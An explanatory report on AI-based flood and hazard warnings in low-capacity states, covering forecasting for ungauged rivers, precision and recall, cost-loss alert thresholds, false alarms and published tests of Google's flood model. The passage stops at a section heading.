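# AI disaster warnings in low-capacity states: false alarms, missed events and local judgement

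## Automated hazard warnings and the states that rely on them

An early warning system consists of the instruments, forecasts, decisions and messages through which people learn that a flood, storm or other hazard is coming, early enough to protect themselves. The United Nations definition covers risk assessment, communication and preparedness as well as forecasting. LEAP's *AI for Early Warning Systems and Anticipatory Action*, a panel summary from a US research centre on AI and climate, gives the full definition. Traditionally, a government's own weather and river services did this work. Machine-learning models now do some of it, and foreign companies and agencies often run them. These models extract statistical patterns from past records instead of solving equations written by scientists.

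Automated hazard warnings matter most in low-capacity states, meaning countries whose public services lack the staff, instruments or money to produce, check and deliver warnings reliably. These countries gain the most from forecasts they could not have made themselves, but they are also the least able to notice when those forecasts are wrong.

### One flood warning, step by step

Suppose heavy rain falls in the hills above a market town, and the flood will take three days to travel down the river.

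A flood warning starts with readings from rain gauges in the hills and a river gauge upstream, which a technician checks for faults. For example, a river gauge that shows exactly the same height for a week has probably jammed.

A hydrologist then feeds the readings into a model that uses rainfall and the current river level to produce a forecast, such as 7.2 metres at the town bridge on Thursday. The hydrologist compares the forecast with the upstream gauge and past floods, and may correct it, perhaps because the model tends to overestimate river levels when the soil is dry.

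Whether a forecast of 7.2 metres calls for a warning depends on the alert threshold, the forecast value or probability above which a warning goes out. The natural reference point for the threshold is the danger level, the river height at which damage begins at that place. Here it is 7.0 metres, where water comes over the embankment beside the market. A duty forecaster decides whether a forecast 20 centimetres above the danger level justifies a warning, given its margin of error. Somebody who knows the town will also know whether last year's repairs raised the embankment.

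The disaster agency writes the message, picks the districts and sends it out. *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (Global Issues, 2026) describes a tea farmer in Rwanda's Karongi district who heard through women's cooperatives, text messages, local radio and loudspeakers that heavy rain would arrive within 48 hours. She reinforced her terraces, cleared the water channels and stored her dried leaves. Acting on the warning is the last step, and it also requires judgement, because a village leader has to decide whether the road to the shelter is still passable.

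A fully automated flood warning system uses satellite rainfall estimates and a global weather forecast instead of gauges, and a neural network instead of a local river model. It sets the warning threshold from statistics on the network's past output and sends alerts to phones. None of these steps needs a person in the country. A national service can still have its forecaster decide on the threshold or the message, but only if someone designs the system to allow this and pays for the forecaster.

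Two recent cases show some of what people in the warning chain contribute. *Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks* (Jessop, Aquino and Sharma, 2026) describes more than 60 volunteers in eastern Lima. One of them, Raquel Izarra, climbs to her roof twice a day in the rainy season, reads a homemade rain gauge and sends the figure to the authorities by WhatsApp. The volunteers also know how many days of rain it takes before the ravine above them gives way. In Nepal in August 2026, a glacier collapse sent a torrent of rock, ice and water down a valley that already had monsoon flood warnings. The torrent swept many people away before they could send the data that would have triggered an alert. Some people further up the valley telephoned those below, and a headmaster, Rajendra Dawadi, moved 900 pupils out of his school without an official alert.

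The Nepal story is strong evidence that an informal warning can make up for a missing official one, but it doesn't tell us much about how often that happens, because reporters write about the headmaster who evacuated and was right, and seldom about one who evacuated unnecessarily or waited.

### Forecasting a river that nobody measures

Hydrologists traditionally build a separate flood model for each river. The model simulates how water moves through soil, snow and channels. Hydrologists cannot directly measure some of its parameters, such as how fast the soil drains, across a whole catchment, so they adjust them until the simulated flow matches a long record from that river. In an ungauged basin, a catchment with no flow measurements, they have no data to tune or check the model, so it stays unreliable.

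The machine-learning approach trains a single network on flow records from many gauged rivers around the world. For each river and each day, the network takes in recent and forecast weather (rain, temperature, snow) and fixed descriptions of the catchment, such as its area, slope, soil and vegetation, and estimates the flow. Training repeatedly compares these estimates with the gauge records and adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the error.

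Pooling data from many catchments makes transfer possible. One set of weights has to serve both a steep, wet catchment and a flat, dry one, so the network can reduce its error on both only by using the catchment descriptions to treat them differently. It thereby learns a general relation between weather, terrain and flow. Long short-term memory networks, a common type for this task, also carry a set of numbers forward from each day to the next. These numbers can come to track conditions such as waterlogged soil, so that the network predicts a larger flood from the same storm after a wet month.

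The network needs river gauge readings only for training, when it learns to match them. Engineers can run the trained network on a river without a gauge, because every input can come from satellites, maps and global weather forecasts. Researchers test this by withholding some gauged rivers from training and forecasting them as though they had no gauge. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) found that, in tests of ungauged basins, Google's network was at least as reliable five days ahead as the leading global system was for the same day.

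Floods disproportionately affect developing countries, which often lack dense networks of river gauges, as Nearing and colleagues note. The older forecasting method therefore works worst where forecasts are most needed. A neural network trained on data pooled from many rivers can give these countries forecasts they could not otherwise have, but it has two drawbacks.

Using a neural network to forecast floods on a river without a gauge has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that the river resembles some of the rivers in the training set. That may not be true of a river whose flow depends on when a dam operator opens the gates, or one that disappears into the sand for most of the year. Second, the lack of a gauge, which is the reason for using the network, also leaves forecasters without measurements to check its forecasts against. Researchers can check forecasts for a river withheld from training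 because that river has a gauge, but on an unmeasured river, forecasters may not learn that a forecast was wrong until the flood arrives.

Sparse weather stations add to the problem because the model's rainfall inputs are themselves forecasts. *Early Warnings for All in Focus* (2025), published by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, cites a study by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The study found that completing the basic global network of stations cut forecast uncertainty in under-observed regions by up to 30%. WMO expects fewer false alerts as a result.

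### Counting the errors

A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the event. A missed event is one that comes without a warning, or with a warning too weak to prompt action. The table gives invented counts for one town over 20 years, with one forecast a day and eight days of flooding.

| | Flood | No flood | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sent | 6 | 6 (false alarms) | 12 |
| No warning | 2 (missed events) | 7,291 | 7,293 |
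| Total days | 8 | 7,297 | 7,305 |

Precision is the share of warnings that are followed by the event, and recall is the share of events that are preceded by a warning. If a system issues 12 flood warnings and 6 are followed by floods, its precision is 50%. If 8 floods occur in total and the system warned of 6, its recall is 75%. Lowering the alert threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, because the system catches more floods but also issues more false alarms. Raising the threshold does the reverse.

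Overall accuracy is close to useless here. This system was right on 7,297 of 7,305 days, or 99.9%, but a system that never sent a warning would have been right on just as many days and missed all eight floods. "False alarm rate" also needs care, because the forecasting literature uses similar names for two different measures. One is the share of warnings that were false, which was half in the table and is the measure that people living in the town will notice. The other is the share of dry days on which the system sent a false warning, which was less than one in a thousand.

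The counts also depend on the rules evaluators choose for matching warnings to events. If floodwater arrives two days later than forecast, or reaches the next village instead, an evaluator can score the warning as a hit or as a false alarm plus a miss. Two studies of the same model can report quite different precision for this reason alone.

Return period is the average interval between events of at least a given size. The town flooded eight times in 20 years, so its floods are roughly 2.5-year floods. A 10-year flood has a one in ten chance of occurring in any year, so a decade can pass without one or bring several. A river gauge that has operated for five years has a 59% chance of never having recorded one. Twenty years of records contain two on average, and with two events recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A single river therefore provides almost no statistics on the floods that kill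 the most people.

Lead time is the time between a forecast and the event it forecasts; a nowcast has a lead time of zero. Errors generally grow with lead time, so a precision figure means little without the lead time. The lead time people need varies widely. Paola Moschella, who heads glacier research at a Peruvian state institute, told Jessop and colleagues that authorities there have only 15 to 20 minutes to respond once a debris flow begins.

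### What a low-capacity state lacks

By October 2025, WMO had assessed monitoring and forecasting in 62 countries. Half had only basic capacity, and another 16% had less than that. In an earlier round covering 30 countries, WMO (2023) put 23% in the lowest group. The drop from 23% to 16% does not prove progress, because the later figure covers twice as many countries and the initiative began with the most vulnerable ones.

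The most visible gap is in weather stations. WMO's Global Basic Observing Network sets a minimum density and reporting schedule for them. WMO found that no least developed country has its full quota, although the number of compliant stations in those countries tripled in two years. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that some European countries have more stations meeting global standards than all of Africa, Global Issues reported. Satellites fill only part of the gap, since 56% of WMO's members use satellite data for at least one hazard and 20% use it for all the hazards they consider a priority.

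Countries then have to transmit their readings. About 12% of WMO members, mostly least developed countries and small island states, have internet connections slower than 10 megabits per second, and a fifth still handle their data by hand. Weak links between institutions also cause delays. WMO found that most of the first 30 countries had no systematic procedure for exchanging data between agencies, and that many had laws that left each agency's role in a warning unclear.

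Staffing is harder to quantify, but a rough calculation shows the difficulty. Keeping one forecasting desk open around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which is more than four full-time jobs, or in practice five or six people to cover illness and leave. A service with three forecasters cannot watch a river overnight. One desk in each of the 30 countries that WMO first assessed would take at least 150 people. By comparison, ClimDev-Africa, a programme that supported projects in 17 African countries between 2011 and 2023, trained a little over 60 meteorological specialists, according to the African Development Bank's *Africa's Early Warning Systems Now Shield 42 Million Africans, AfDB Tells COP31* (2026).

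Most of these problems stem from a lack of money. James Kinyangi of the African Development Bank told Jessop and colleagues that Africa needs a further $5 billion to $10 billion of investment in warning systems. About $2 billion has gone to warning systems worldwide since 2022. A bank portfolio of 41 projects worth about $322 million will rehabilitate 344 weather, climate and river stations and raise the number of countries it covers from six to 12. The systems also cost money to run, and households bear some of that cost. Izarra said that volunteers in Lima sometimes stop monitoring because they have to earn a living, and that in poor areas even the monthly phone bill is a struggle.

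The international bodies that support weak services have their own shortages. Health Policy Watch's *WMO Calls for Countries to Ramp Up Early Warning Systems* puts WMO's combined budget for 2026 and 2027 at $138.7 million, with 7.2% less for staff, at a time when the United States had not yet paid its commitments for 2024 and 2025. Pardikar (2026) reported in *One Glimmer of Hope from COP31* that negotiators at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026 did agree on the need to support global monitoring systems threatened by gaps in US funding.

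### Early Warnings for All

In March 2022 UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced that the UN would work to bring every person on Earth under an early warning system within five years. The initiative, Early Warnings for All, has a deadline of the end of 2027 (WMO, 2023). Its four lead organisations are WMO, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, the International Telecommunication Union and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation. They divide the work into four "pillars": knowledge of the risks, monitoring and forecasting, sending out warnings, and preparing people to respond.

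By November 2026, 136 countries, or 70%, reported having a multi-hazard warning system, which covers several kinds of hazard. That was up from 119, or 60%, in WMO's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025). In Africa the share is about 40%. Countries report their own status, and the count includes partial systems. Only 64 of the 136 have capability across all four pillars, according to a draft of the 2026 count that Jessop and colleagues saw. At 17 new countries a year, the remaining 58 or so would need more than three more years. The head of the UN's disaster office told the same reporters that the 2027 target was unlikely to be met. CREWS (2026), an international fund for warning systems in least developed countries and small island states, plans for 2030 instead.

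In support of the effort, officials most often quote the figure that countries with substantial or comprehensive warning systems have disaster death rates 6.1 times lower than countries with limited or moderate ones. Warnings very probably save lives, but this ratio doesn't measure how many, because countries with good warning systems also tend to have sturdier houses, better roads and more hospitals.

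Official coverage also does not guarantee that people receive a warning they can use. In the Lloyd's Register Foundation's World Risk Poll, 80% of people who had been through a disaster in the previous five years had received at least one warning, ranging from 95% in East Asia to 47% in Central and Western Africa. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, fewer than half of those who received a warning were able to act on it. Cell broadcast, which sends a message to every phone within range of a mast, could cheaply fix part of the delivery problem. It is fully running in 38 countries, and the UN estimates that extending it to all countries and maintaining it for three years would cost $500 million. It would not help people who receive the message but have nowhere to go.

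### Who supplies the forecasts, and what the evidence has to settle

States have long relied on forecasts from abroad. WMO reports that about three-quarters of its members use products from its worldwide network of forecasting centres, and its flash-flood guidance serves more than 70 countries. Automated systems add suppliers who can reach the public directly. Google's Flood Hub publishes free river forecasts up to seven days ahead and covered more than 80 countries by 2024. ECMWF, an intergovernmental centre, runs a global weather model whose output many other systems use as input. China's weather agency offers other countries a warning platform called MAZU.

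Aid agencies both use forecasts and help to make them. The World Food Programme works with Oxford University, ECMWF and the weather services of Kenya and Ethiopia on a network that turns ECMWF's coarse global forecast into detailed local rainfall forecasts, without the supercomputer that a conventional regional model needs. Agencies also release aid before a disaster when a forecast crosses an agreed trigger, a practice known as anticipatory action. Global Issues reported that they did so 146 times in 54 countries in 2025 and reached 9.6 million people.

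Governments disagree about how directly these suppliers should communicate with the public. LEAP notes that some are happy for Google to send alerts straight to people's phones, while others use Google's forecasts in their own procedures or insist on full control over public alerts.

How well automated warnings serve a low-capacity state depends first on the thresholds that trigger them. A network can forecast a river's flow quite accurately and still send useless warnings if the threshold is unrelated to the height at which water enters houses. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and the right choice depends on how much harm a false alarm and a missed flood would each do, which differs for a farmer, a ministry and an aid agency.

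Trust is a separate issue because even a correct warning doesn't help people who ignore it. The evidence has to show whether false alarms make people stop responding, whether missed events do more harm, and whether it matters if the message comes from a foreign company rather than the national service or a neighbour.

Contesting a warning means checking the model's output against other evidence and, with the authority to do so, changing, delaying or withdrawing it. This requires a second source of information, a person on duty, and a law or agreement that gives that person the final say. The capacity figures suggest that many countries lack at least one of these. Contesting a warning also takes time. A forecaster with three days before a flood arrives can telephone the district upstream, but with the 15 or 20 minutes that Moschella described, any checking has to happen beforehand, when people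 decide what will trigger the alarm.

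## Setting an alert threshold: costs, rare events and local danger levels

A forecaster deciding whether to issue a flood warning has to weigh the risk of a false alarm against the risk of missing a flood. Meteorologists do this with the cost-loss model, which goes back at least to a 1922 article by the Swedish scientist Anders Ångström.

### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of acting on a warning, L the loss that acting would avoid if the flood came, and p the probability of the flood. A town that acts pays C whether or not the river rises. A town that does nothing pays L if the flood comes and nothing if it doesn't, which averages p × L over many such forecasts. Acting is cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, or

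p > C/L

The ratio C/L is therefore the best alert threshold. Richardson derives it for users of ECMWF's forecasts in *Predictability and economic value* and adds that choosing a suitable threshold requires knowing the user's ratio. L covers only the loss that the action prevents. An evacuation saves people and perhaps their animals, but the houses flood anyway, so L excludes damage to houses.

Suppose two organisations receive the same forecast, a 25% chance of a flood in four days (all figures here are invented). A district government could evacuate 10,000 people at about $40 each for transport, food and lost wages. An aid agency could send $50 to each of 2,000 households, or $100,000 in total. If the river stays down, poor households still benefit from the money, so the agency estimates the waste at only $20,000, mostly delivery costs and the good the money could have done elsewhere. If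 the flood comes, families who already have the cash can move livestock and store food.

| | Evacuation | Cash payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting (C) | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Loss avoided if the flood comes (L) | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Threshold (C/L) | 40% | 10% |
| Average loss from not acting at 25% | $250,000 | $50,000 |

The agency should pay and the district should not evacuate, although both believe the same forecast.

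The 40% threshold leaves out deaths, however. If the district expects an evacuation to save lives that it values at $3 million, L rises to $4 million and the threshold falls to 10%. Any evacuation threshold implies a value for the lives at stake, even if nobody states it.

Few cost-loss ratios have been measured, and most are low. Richardson lists 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. These commercial decisions are very different from those in a floodplain village, but they suggest that waiting until a flood is more likely than not usually sets the alert threshold too high. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learning weather model, also notes that preparing for an extreme event often makes sense even when its probability is small.

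Because C/L differs so much between people, a single yes-or-no warning suits few of them. Richardson examined ECMWF's single forecast, made five days ahead, of whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in a day. Users with a C/L near 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit. When ECMWF supplied probabilities instead, and each user acted at their own threshold, a much wider range of users benefited. An engineer who sets one alert level for every phone in a district is in effect choosing one C/L for everyone who lives there.

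### Why most warnings of rare floods are false alarms

In this example, a model catches 90% of floods and wrongly forecasts a flood on one dry day in a thousand. It makes one forecast a day, each flood lasts one day, and both error rates are the same for floods of every size. The averages over 100 years are as follows.

| | 2-year flood | 100-year flood |
|---|---|---|
| Floods | 50 | 1 |
| Floods with a warning | 45 | 0.9 |
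| False alarms | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Precision | 55% | 2.4% |

The model is equally skilful in both columns. A century has about 36,500 dry days, so if the model wrongly warns on one in a thousand of them, it gives about 36 false alarms, far more than the number of correct warnings it can give for a single flood.

Assuming equal error rates understates the model's precision for rare floods, because a real model would forecast a 100-year flow less often than a 2-year flow and so raise fewer false alarms about it. To reach a precision of 50% for the 100-year flood, though, it could raise a false alarm on only about one dry day in 40,000. Thirty years of records contain about 11,000 days, too few to confirm such a rate on a single river. Assuming that events last one day matters less. A badly forecast storm may produce three wrong days in a row, which residents will remember as one false alarm,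 but floods last several days too.

A warning with a precision of 2.4% can still be useful. The chance of a 100-year flood is about one in 36,500 on an ordinary day and about one in 42 after the warning, almost 900 times higher. Users can compare the 2.4% directly with their C/L. The aid agency and the district in the example should not act on it, but someone should if their precaution, such as moving a motorbike uphill for the night, costs a hundredth of the possible loss.

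Overall accuracy hides this problem. In 1884 a US Army sergeant named Finley published tornado forecasts that were more than 95% correct, and critics objected within months (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

The cost-loss rule also produces false alarms by design. When an aid agency with a 10% threshold pays out on a 12% forecast, about seven times in eight the disaster won't happen. In its guide to checking forecasts, CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, says forecasters may be right to over-forecast fog at airports deliberately because missing it is so expensive.

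### A rare flow is not always a dangerous one

On a river without a gauge, nobody has a record of the water level at which houses flood, so engineers usually set the alert threshold by return period. *Hapi* (2026), which tests a neural network on rivers across the United States, takes the flow for each return period from the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a global river model. To calculate such flows, hydrologists run a model over past decades, pick out the highest flow in each year and fit a statistical curve to those peaks. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) uses return periods from 1.5 to 500 years. The flows for the longest periods are extrapolations well beyond any record.

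Return periods have an advantage where measurements are lacking. If a model always underestimates the flow by 30%, its 5-year level is also 30% too low, so its forecasts still cross that level at about the right time. Evaluators disagree about whether to score a model against its own levels or the river's, and the choice affects the published results for Google's model. *AIFL* (2026), a paper on another global river model, reports scores both ways.

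A return period measures only how unusual a flow is. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* acknowledges that a 20-year flow doesn't necessarily cause a flood. An embankment raises the flow at which damage begins. A dam can hold back a flood that the model forecasts, or its operators can release water on a day without rain. If silt has raised the riverbed, a flow that used to be harmless can spill over the banks. Near the coast, a high tide slows the river's drainage, so the same flow produces a higher water level. The harm also depends on the season, since shallow water that doesn't damage a harvested field can ruin standing rice.

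A mismatch between the alert threshold and the local danger level can produce false alarms even when every forecast is perfect. Suppose an embankment holds back anything up to a 20-year flood, and the system sends an alert at the 5-year level. The river passes the alert level in 20% of years and the embankment in 5%, so the town stays dry in three out of four years with an alert.

Suppose farmers on a floodplain harvest rice in late April, and the river reaches its yearly peak during the July monsoon, when the fields are empty. The return periods are calculated from yearly peaks, so they reflect July flows. A storm in mid-April produces half the 2-year flow, exactly as the model forecast, and destroys the crop. The system sends no alert because the flow is below the threshold, and a better model wouldn't have changed that.

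Flood maps built on return periods show the same problem. *EuroFlood* (2026) compares floods seen by satellite with modelled maps at Zutphen, a town on the river IJssel in the Netherlands, one of the world's best-mapped countries. Even on the 500-year map, 5.1% of the area that had flooded lay outside the modelled flood zone. Model error may not be the only reason, because the maps leave out flooding from local rain and from the sea, which makes them too small. They also assume that no flood defences exist, which has the opposite effect.

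An official danger level is also an imperfect guide. *HaorFloodAlert* (2026) describes a machine-learning system for flash floods in the haor wetlands of Bangladesh and checks it against a river gauge whose danger mark is 6.05 metres. On 43 dates labelled as floods in its records, the gauge averaged 5.77 metres, below the mark. Either land around the gauge floods before the river reaches the mark, or many of the labelled dates fall days away from the peak.

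In a live run in May and June 2026, the system gave two high-risk alerts. The river then rose to within 23 centimetres of the danger mark after the first and within 6 centimetres after the second. The paper counts both alerts as successes, although, scored strictly against the danger mark, neither had been followed by a flood by the end of the run. Between the two alerts, the system's flood probability fell to 4.4% while the water was still high, because the forecast rain was easing. A threshold for ending an alert therefore has to account for the water already in the river.

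A Red Cross project in north-east Uganda estimated a danger level with hardly any measurements, as only one river in the pilot area had a gauge. *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team compared the dates of eight flood records from disaster databases and 13 newspaper reports with GloFAS's simulated river flows for 2009 to 2014. The team set the danger level at the 95th percentile of daily flow. Simulated flow exceeded it in 2010, 2011 and 2012, the years with reported floods, and in none of the other three. A threshold below the 93rd percentile would also have counted years without disasters as flood years. The chosen level is similar to a 2-year flood, but evidence of damage supports it.

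The fit is loose, since the 2012 reports came well after the simulated peak, and some floods probably never reached a newspaper or a database. The comparison also has to be redone after each model update, because an update can change how much flow counts as dangerous. GloFAS's developers had already updated the model several times by the time the paper appeared, and a weather service with three forecasters will struggle to spare someone for this work.

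A danger level also applies only to its own stretch of river. In Google's *Advanced Flood Hub features for aid organizations and governments*, Abir Chowdhury of the charity GiveDirectly explains that aid triggers in Bangladesh usually cover whole districts. The same trigger then applies to villages both behind and in front of an embankment.

### Why the average forecast can miss the flood

Forecasters express uncertainty by running a model many times with slightly different inputs, producing a set of forecasts called an ensemble. Suppose 50 runs forecast the river at the market town, where the danger level is 7.0 metres. Forty runs stay below that level and average 6.4 metres, and ten go above it and average 7.6. The mean of all 50 is 6.64 metres, which is below the danger level, so an alert based on the mean would not go out. Yet ten of the 50 runs, or 20%, forecast a flood, so the aid agency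 with a threshold of 10% ought to pay. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), on a system for forecasting extreme rain a few hours ahead, also calculates probabilities as the share of runs that cross the threshold.

Suppose the water levels in the forty lower runs would cause no damage and those in the ten higher runs would cause $1 million each. The average damage is $200,000, even though the average water level would cause none. A British technical report, *Applying probabilistic flood forecasting in FIM* (flood incident management), recommends this calculation as its most detailed method. The service estimates the damage at each forecast level, averages the estimates, and acts if the average exceeds the cost of acting. In the report's simplest method, the service sets a probability threshold from judgement and local knowledge, which a small service can do without a damage curve.

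A user who prefers metres to probabilities can reach the same decision from a quantile, a level that the river has a stated chance of exceeding. With a C/L of 10%, the user looks up the level that the river has a 10% chance of exceeding and acts if it is above 7.0 metres. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) works out this version of the cost-loss rule.

Some machine-learning models give only one number for each river and day. Training that penalises squared error pulls that number towards the mean of the possible outcomes, so it doesn't show a small chance of a dangerous flood. Tran, Huan and colleagues write in *Reimagining How Flood Warnings Can Inform Decision-Making and Community Actions* that current models often underestimate extreme events because their training data contain so few of them. Lowering the alert threshold helps a little, but a single forecast of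 6.6 metres doesn't show whether the river will almost certainly stay at that level or might reach 8 metres.

Forecasting rare events also requires large ensembles. Fifty runs can't produce a probability between zero and 2%, but a user with a C/L of 1% needs to distinguish probabilities in that range. In Richardson's idealised calculations for an event that happens 1% of the time, users with low C/L ratios kept gaining from larger ensembles up to several hundred runs.

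### Probabilities that match what happens

*Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) notes that the cost-loss ratio (C/L) is the right threshold only for a perfectly calibrated forecast. In a calibrated forecast, events given a 30% chance occur about 30% of the time. If floods follow only 15% of the forecasts that give them a 30% chance, an organisation with a C/L of 20% will act on those forecasts when it shouldn't.

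Richardson's remedy is to relabel the probabilities, here by reading 30% as 15%. That requires a record of past forecasts and what followed them. If a system gives 100 perfectly calibrated forecasts of 10%, anywhere from four to 16 floods could easily follow. If a river receives one 10% forecast of a 10-year flood each year, collecting 100 forecasts takes a century. Forecasters can collect them faster by pooling many rivers, but then they have to assume that the model errs in the same way on all of them.

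Coughlan de Perez and colleagues compared 2,014 days of forecasts and gauge readings in Uganda. The margin of error on the calibration ran almost from 0% to 100%, so they instead estimated the chance that a trigger would cause more false alarms than Red Cross managers would accept. The managers had said they would accept acting in vain about half the time when handing out water purification supplies, digging drainage trenches and moving food to high ground. The researchers counted an action as useful if a flood came within 30 days, roughly as long as the supplies would last, and resampled the record 10,000 times. The chance of an unacceptable trigger was 24% if the Red Cross acted at a forecast probability of 30%, and 18% if it waited for 70%. More than doubling the trigger reduced the risk only slightly because the record was too short to tell good triggers from bad ones.

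The managers' figure of 50% is itself uncertain. The researchers point out that people who answer 50% often mean that they don't know.

### Adding distrust to the cost of a false alarm

The basic rule charges a false alarm only for the wasted action. Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015), in *Forecast-based financing*, add an extra cost for acting in vain, which covers damage to reputation and the "cry wolf" effect, people's tendency to ignore warnings after false alarms. Call this extra cost D. Acting now costs C, plus D whenever the flood fails to arrive, so the average is C + (1 − p) × D. Acting is worthwhile when p × L exceeds that sum, which rearranges to

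p > (C + D)/(L + D)

If D is zero, this is the same as the old rule. With a D of $30,000, the aid agency's threshold rises from 10% to 22%. As D grows without limit, the threshold approaches 100%, and some people hold that they should act only when a disaster is practically certain. The Uganda Red Cross dropped evacuation from its plan because about a quarter of the people it asked were not willing to evacuate in vain at all.

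False alarms of this kind happen. The Netherlands evacuated about 200,000 people in 1995, but the dykes held. In southern Africa, farmers planted less because of a drought forecast linked to the 1998 El Niño. The drought never came, and the backlash showed that many people had mistaken a raised chance of low rainfall for a firm prediction.

Coughlan de Perez and colleagues (2015) use the example of a British trial of rainfall alerts in which floods followed 9 of 36 advisories. If false alarms carry no extra cost, an emergency service should act on such an advisory when its C/L is below 25%. If each false alarm adds a cost equal to that of the action, the limit drops to 14%. Emergency responders said that awareness raising would be the only feasible step unless at least 70% of alerts proved correct. That requirement is hard to justify for cheap measures unless D is very large.

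### Households that do not calculate

Critics object that the people who receive warnings don't minimise average costs. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers running up the hill for an hour, at $10 an hour, cost $60, and three sheep at $200 each are worth $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, and up to 90% of his shouts could be false. Aesop's villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith conclude that the cost-loss model prescribes what people ought to do but doesn't describe how they behave.

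Some of the reasons, according to Tran and colleagues, are that people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, cling to the first figure they hear, and trust vivid memories of past floods over statistics. Roulston and Smith point out that whether a family leaves may also depend on whether the neighbours are leaving.

Some of this is rational. Richardson admits that the model assumes a user who cares only about the long-run average and can express every consequence as a number. A family that owns one cow can't average its loss over the long run. Its real L is larger than the cow's price, which is a reason to act at a lower probability, but a day's lost wages may mean a day without food, so its real C is larger too, and an outsider can't tell which effect is larger.

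Lopez, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues suggest checking that a trigger makes sense for every plausible cost and loss. If a village's cost-loss ratio (the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent) could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, a forecast probability of 30% justifies acting and one of 3% does not. At 12%, the right choice depends on where in that range the village falls, and somebody who knows the village should decide.

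### When fewer warnings are justified

Roulston and Smith modelled how far forecasters should raise the threshold to keep people responding, assuming that the share who obey depends on the threshold and on how strongly false alarms put them off. Among people who are mildly intolerant of false alarms, 40% obey if warnings go out at a probability of 1%, and 79% obey if forecasters wait for 30%. When acting costs 1% of the loss and confident forecasts are common, 30% is the best threshold, and it cuts total costs by more than half compared with the 1% that the basic rule recommends.

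Raising the threshold saves less than 5% when events are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms. Such users respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can rarely give for rare events. The UK Met Office, which used a threshold of 60% for early warnings of severe weather, was probably in this situation. Roulston and Smith also stress that the link between false alarms and obedience to warnings is poorly understood. They assumed the shape of this link, so surveys and trials would have to measure how strong the effect is in real households.

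A warning service that stays silent for fear of causing distrust can calculate how much harm it is assuming a false alarm would do. In the earlier evacuation example, evacuating costs $400,000 and avoids a $4 million loss, including lives, if a flood comes. If the chance of a flood is 25%, staying silent makes sense only if a false alarm would do more than $800,000 of harm to future responses, twice the cost of the evacuation. An official who can't defend an estimate that high can't justify silence on the grounds of distrust.

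That harm counts only if it falls on the public. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues (2015) observe that people blame the decision-maker when a hazard fails to arrive, and that many staff won't act without complete certainty. Damage to an official's career is a real harm, but it doesn't belong in the sum of harms to the public. That sum should include the trust that a missed flood destroys. Liability can also encourage warnings, and Tran and colleagues expect agencies that fear blame for a missed event to issue them too often and too widely.

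Waiting for certainty also leaves less time to act. In Uganda, moving food to storage on high ground takes seven days, and distributing water purification supplies takes four. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* describes the resulting choice between acting early on a poor forecast and taking a less effective measure later. Often the solution is to start with cheap measures. At a flood probability of 15%, a district can check the shelters, put drivers on standby and tell people that a flood is possible, then wait for a firmer forecast before ordering an evacuation.

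## River-flood models tested against past floods

Waiting to see how many 10-year floods a new model predicts could take thirty years, so researchers instead run the model over past decades, compare its flows with gauge records, and count the hits, false alarms and missed events. Most of the evidence on the river models that now serve low-capacity states comes from such tests, and the results depend heavily on the rules for counting hits and errors. Google's researchers concluded that the first version of their global model predicts extreme floods reliably. Another team scored the same model output under stricter rules and concluded that more than 90% of its warnings of large floods were wrong.

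### Google's own test

Nearing and colleagues had a combined 152,259 years of data from 5,680 gauges. To imitate rivers without gauges, they split the gauges at random into ten groups and forecast each group with a network trained on the other nine. They also excluded the test years from the training data.

Nearing and colleagues scored the forecasts using two thresholds for each return period at each gauge, one calculated from the measured flows and one from the modelled flows. For example, if the model underestimates flows at a gauge, the 5-year flood there might be 500 cubic metres per second in the measurements but 400 in the model. They would then count a hit if the measured flow rose above 500 and the modelled flow rose above 400 within two days of each other.

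They summarised the counts with the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. A system with 50% precision and 75% recall scores 0.6. One that is right every time it warns but catches only 5% of floods scores less than 0.1.

The benchmark was GloFAS, the European system run by ECMWF, which simulates the movement of water with physical equations. In nowcasts, Google's network had the higher F1 score at 70% of gauges for 2-year floods, 60% for 5-year floods and 49% for 10-year floods. For 10-year floods, ties were common and GloFAS did better at only about a quarter of gauges. Google's five-day forecasts matched GloFAS's nowcasts for floods up to the 5-year level. GloFAS had an advantage in the test, because its developers had tuned it on some of the same rivers and years.

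Under Google's own scoring rules, the network's average F1 for 5-year floods ranged from 0.21 in South America, one of the continents with the most to gain from better warnings, to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.21 means that about one warning in five is correct and the network catches about one flood in five. The network did not significantly outperform GloFAS for 5- and 10-year floods in Asia, or for yearly floods in Africa.

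### The same output under stricter rules

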